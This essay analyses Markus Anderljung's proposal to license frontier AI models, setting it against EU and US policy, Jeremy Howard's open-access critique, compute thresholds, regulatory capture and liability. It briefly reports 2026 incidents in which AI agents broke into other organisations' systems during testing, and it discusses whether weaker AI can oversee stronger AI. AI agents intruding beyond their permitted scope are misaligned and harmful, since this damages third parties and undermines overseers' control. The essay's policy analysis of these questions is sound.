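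Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The case may expose a gap in the law. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers object that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover testing. If they are right, the EU lacks the control over development that Anderljung wanted a developer's licence to provide.

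The AI Office may also be too small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A licensing regime would need even more staff, because officials would have to decide on every frontier model instead of choosing which to investigate.

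### The American arrangements of June 2026

The United States has come closer to licensing in practice. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing.

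Like Anderljung's deployment licence, the arrangement lets officials hold back a model before the public can use it. But his licence depends on standards that outside experts help write and that a company can prepare for. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Outsiders therefore can't check what a model must do to pass, or whether officials treat competing companies alike.

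## Protecting open research and competition, and where he is unsure

Officials who can hold back a model also affect who can study it, build on it and compete with its maker. Anderljung would protect researchers and small companies mainly by keeping the rules narrow. By his 2023 count, the licences would apply to fewer than a dozen released models a year. The ladder of responsibilities he described on The Inside View would also spare developers that use little compute.

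Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that if an assessment found almost no added danger from a model above the threshold, "maybe it's even OK to sort of open source it". He expected most frontier models to fall into a middle group that companies could release with safeguards and monitoring. The company might also have to give others a means of defence, such as a program that detects text written by the model.

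Anderljung and colleagues also propose that governments help smaller developers with the cost of compliance. They value open models because these make AI cheaper to use and let academics study larger models than they otherwise could, which helps the public hold developers to account. For frontier models, they suggest a delay like the one used in computer security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet until the maker has had time to release a patch. Developers would likewise keep potentially dangerous weights private until they could show that release was safe.

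A security embargo ends when the patch is ready, but nobody knows when, or whether, a defence against a dangerous AI capability will be ready, so the delay could become a permanent ban. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) discusses the risks and benefits of open release, and other ways to achieve the same aims. Anderljung, Korinek and Garfinkel were among the authors.

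### Howard's case against restricting access

Jeremy Howard's criticism of the white paper began as a "red team" review, a search for its weaknesses. Anderljung and his co-author Jade Leung gave him advance copies, and another co-author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen the argument. GovAI described the 2023 webinar, where Howard and Irene Solaiman responded to the paper, as a "frank discussion" of its advantages and drawbacks.

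In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) says that if AI progress levels off, he thinks the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might let companies capture the regulation of a valuable product, which would be a shame but tolerable. His main argument is about what happens if AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is also the case where Anderljung most wants rules.

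The argument starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is incapable of harm, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model. A company that has to guarantee safety must therefore keep the model to itself and sell a restricted service. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its internals and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else grows.

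Anyone who wants power then has a strong reason to get a full model too. Some will steal the weights or bribe an employee. Others will pay for their own training run, which Howard put at about $100 million, well within the budget of hundreds of companies and most governments. He expects large companies, states and criminals to end up with the full models, while law-abiding people have only the restricted service and can't defend themselves.

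He thought licensing would make this worse. A newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one, and the board granting it could become the most powerful group in the world. He also thought limits on compute would fail, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together. To stop them, a government would have to watch what people do on their own machines.

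Howard would regulate high-risk uses instead, protect places such as chemical laboratories, and make organisations disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He wants the best models to be open so that many more people can look for threats and work on defences.

### How well the proposal answers him

Howard and Anderljung agree that model weights are easy to copy. Anderljung concludes that someone should check a model before its weights spread, while Howard concludes that they will spread anyway, so honest people should have them too. Their disagreement depends largely on whether defenders gain more from access than attackers do. Howard's case is stronger for software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it, than for biological weapons, where a model that helps design a vaccine can't also test it on patients and manufacture it within days.

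Howard also says that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The 2026 accidents, in which AI agents acted against real organisations during testing, are evidence against regulating only how models are used. Testing is a kind of use, but rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not have covered it.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety partly addressed enforcement at a Brookings Institution webinar in September 2023. He said that compute strongly predicts what a model can do, and that the United States has substantial influence over the supply of specialised chips. This makes it plausible to monitor large data centres without policing every home computer. Such monitoring would not catch a volunteer network, although Howard himself thought one on the necessary scale would be hard to organise.

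Neither Anderljung nor the paper fully answers the objection about power. Anderljung wants outsiders to examine models partly because he thinks society should "rely as minimally as possible on trusting specific individuals". The public would learn more about the companies this way, but the companies would still have the best models. The paper accepts that regulation can strengthen established companies and says that the people designing it should actively work against this. Subsidies would help a small developer pay for compliance, but they wouldn't give an independent researcher the weights of those models.

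Others have since made similar objections. In a piece summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can't inspect, adapt or control. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to a few private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, rather than openness at all costs. This could exist alongside Anderljung's rules if the commons could hold a licence.

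### The minefield

Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that society is like a group crossing a minefield, with the frontier developers at the front. He thinks regulation should make them look for mines before they step on one. When they find a dangerous kind of model, they flag it, and the rules then forbid others to build that kind.

He doesn't expect the warning flags to work for ever. Some developers will ignore them, and as computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to build the same model. Society therefore has to use the delay to build defences that let it live with the capability.

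How much this helps depends on the danger. Some harms depend on a model's absolute capability. If a model can help someone make a new biological weapon, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't remove the threat. Other harms depend more on how capable the model is relative to others. Anderljung imagined a future GPT-7, built into much of the economy, that could defend against most of what people might attempt with GPT-4.

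Rodriguez said that many people are sceptical of using AI to police AI. Anderljung called the worry sensible but thought there was probably little choice, because the systems would be too useful for anyone to stop their development. He also said that an overseer can be less capable than those it oversees. His example was tax lawyers at investment banks, who understand the tax code better than the officials who check them, though he thought the officials did "an OK job". Rodriguez found this reassuring, but Anderljung said he didn't know how reassuring it was.

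Using the delay to build defences is the least certain part of the plan. In 2026 Jordan Schneider, the sceptical host who had interviewed Anderljung and Korinek, discussed this with the writer Sebastian Mallaby. According to ChinaTalk, the two questioned whether anyone could protect systems well enough against cyberattacks and biological weapons designed with AI.

### How much time the delay provides

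Anderljung estimated in July 2023 that open models were roughly two years behind the most capable ones. He guessed that the gap might grow a little, because companies were publishing less and spending more. Howard wrote in the same month that the best open language models were improving rapidly and matched the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones, but not GPT-4.

The gap is now much shorter than Anderljung's estimate. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts it at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. If so, his estimate was either already too high or soon out of date. AISI's cyber tests also show open models only months behind. With a six-month gap, defenders would have about a quarter of the time he had in mind, which may be enough to patch widely used software but is very little time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

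A country that licenses models also has limited control over the gap. At the Brookings webinar, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, gave the example of Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates that overtook Meta's Llama 2 about two months after Llama 2 became the strongest open model. Thierer doubted that the United States or Europe could control such a release. Anderljung's rules would apply to companies that sold a foreign model in a regulated market, but people could still download the weights from abroad.

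Governments may be able to lengthen the gap without restricting open release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) discusses US trade measures and sanctions against conduct that the government says involved smuggled chips and fraudulent access to AI services. If such conduct helps followers catch up, acting against it would give defenders more time without restricting honest open developers.

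### How a fixed threshold ages

Anderljung told Rodriguez that the compute needed for any particular model would keep falling and that this would be "a big challenge", but he gave no rate. The table shows how the compute needed to produce a capability would fall from 10^26 FLOP at three assumed rates. The last column gives the time until a developer could produce the capability with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

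| Assumed yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

At the middle rate, a developer could reach the same capability after two years with a ninth of the compute, and a rule fixed at 10^26 operations would not apply. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, as the white paper suggests, but the rules would then cover smaller developers. At the paper's 2023 estimate of nearly $100 million for 10^26 operations, a ninth of the compute would cost about $11 million, and less as chips became cheaper. Sparing small developers therefore conflicts with controlling a fixed level of capability, and the conflict gets worse every year.

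If the concern is a model's capability relative to other models, the regulator could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, which would keep the number of regulated models small. Older models would then be exempt, on the assumption that stronger models could be used to defend against them.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Anderljung's idea of requiring a licence to be a frontier developer partly resembles this. A rule based on company size would be less affected by improvements in algorithms, but it would miss a small company that could cheaply reproduce last year's dangerous model.

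### Whether to start at once

Anderljung's first stated doubt was that an early law might lock in bad standards, because researchers still understood little about how the models worked or how to reduce the risks. He had no example ready of this happening elsewhere, but said that requirements are often hard to change once they exist. He worried most that standards that made sense in 2023 would be too weak for later dangers.

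Besides relying on standards that experts can revise, he suggested that a law could set the outcomes and let a regulator change the detailed requirements. Both methods make the rules easier to revise but don't supply the missing knowledge. Without good tests, a regulator can only tell companies to work out what might be dangerous and do their best to check for it, and he feared that such vague instructions would allow poor testing. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses how specific the requirements for frontier developers should be.

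Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that if he could put his regime in place that day, he would. But if he were certain he could do it either that day or a year later, he might choose to wait, though he wasn't confident. These answers are consistent if part of the reason to act immediately is that the chance may not come again.

At the Brookings webinar, his co-author Gillian Hadfield proposed beginning with a smaller step than licensing, a national register of the largest models. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training data, known capabilities and test results, and nobody could sell or use an unregistered model. The register would also give the government some power straight away, because it could refuse registration to a company that supplied a forbidden customer. She expected licences to follow but said governments shouldn't jump to them immediately.

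Thierer, who opposed licensing, was "all right with certain types of registration" and expected the debate to settle on transparency. He wanted the government to use its existing agencies before creating new layers of regulation. Helen Toner and Tim Fist, another of Anderljung's co-authors, reached a similar view of which measures could come first. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), their paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described measures to improve the government's visibility as "shovel-ready" and requirements for security, assessments and risk management as less so. Starting with a register would reduce the danger of locking in bad standards, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model it had properly registered.

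### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture often starts because a regulator needs people who understand the industry, and most of them work in it. Companies that advise on the rules can ask for requirements that are easy for them to meet and hard for their competitors. Officials who used to work for those companies, or hope to later, may share their outlook.

Anderljung thought these concerns were real but "a bit overblown". He distinguished capture from ordinary barriers to entry. A large drug company benefits from rules that smaller rivals struggle to follow, but the public may still be better off with the rules. He thought the important question was whether the industry could bend the rules so far that they were no longer worth having. He recalled that people from the industry had come to dominate some American boards that set electricity prices, and that reformers then changed or dissolved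 them. He admitted he didn't know this history very well.

His remedies were:

- **An open process.** Many outside groups would take part in writing the rules, so that others could see when a company was pushing for its own advantage.
- **Cooling-off periods.** People would have to wait before moving from the regulator to a company it regulates, or in the other direction.
- **Dispersed enforcement.** Existing regulators for different sectors would enforce some of the requirements, because many regulators are harder to capture than one.

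These remedies conflict with other parts of his plan. A long cooling-off period would keep out some of the few people who know how to assess a frontier model, and the EU's AI Office may already have too few of them. Spreading the work among many agencies would divide this expertise further and move the regime closer to the use-based rules that Anderljung considers insufficient. An open process has fewer drawbacks, as long as officials can keep security secrets. It is also the remedy that the unpublished American framework most obviously lacks.

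### Why he thinks liability is not enough

Anderljung also wanted developers to be liable for some of the harm their models cause. Anyone who suffered such harm could sue for compensation. He liked that this would spread enforcement among many people and courts, since a justice system is harder to capture than a single regulator.

Howard also relies on liability, but mainly for people who misuse a model. He would usually hold the developer of a general-purpose tool responsible only if the developer was negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. Making developers liable for more harms would make publishing weights riskier for them, because they can't control what people do with a copy.

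Anderljung gave liability "a really important role" but didn't think it would be enough on its own. A court can order compensation after an accident, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful. That reason weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. The severe harms Anderljung wants to prevent could easily be that large.

### Whether company leaders meant what they said

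In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were asking governments to regulate them, and many people suspected they were trying to shut out competitors. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that, judging from the people he talked to, at least some leaders of frontier companies really believed their technology needed government oversight. He added that regulation can put "a floor on safe behaviour", so a company that wants to be careful has a reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules.

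He was less trusting of the industry as a whole. His "cynical take" was that companies usually fight regulation until they think it is coming, then welcome it and try to influence the details. He also expected Google and Microsoft to gain influence as AI became a commercial product, and thought attitudes might change as a result.

The later record is mixed. OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, which shows that it is willing to accept some restraint. But Truth on the Market reports that Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. This commercial argument favours companies that sell access to closed models.

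Anthropic didn't sign an open letter on open-weight models in the summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of misuse and of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The company also said it had never advocated banning open weights. A crackdown could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, so it is unclear from the request which motive matters more.

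*AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, alleges years of intense lobbying for laws that would lead to regulatory capture or suppress open source. A company could lobby for strict rules out of sincere fear or self-interest. Support for rules that cost the company more than they cost its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

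Concern inside the companies seems to go beyond their leaders. Willison also reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Their signatures support Anderljung's impression of the people he had met, though employees don't decide what their companies lobby for.
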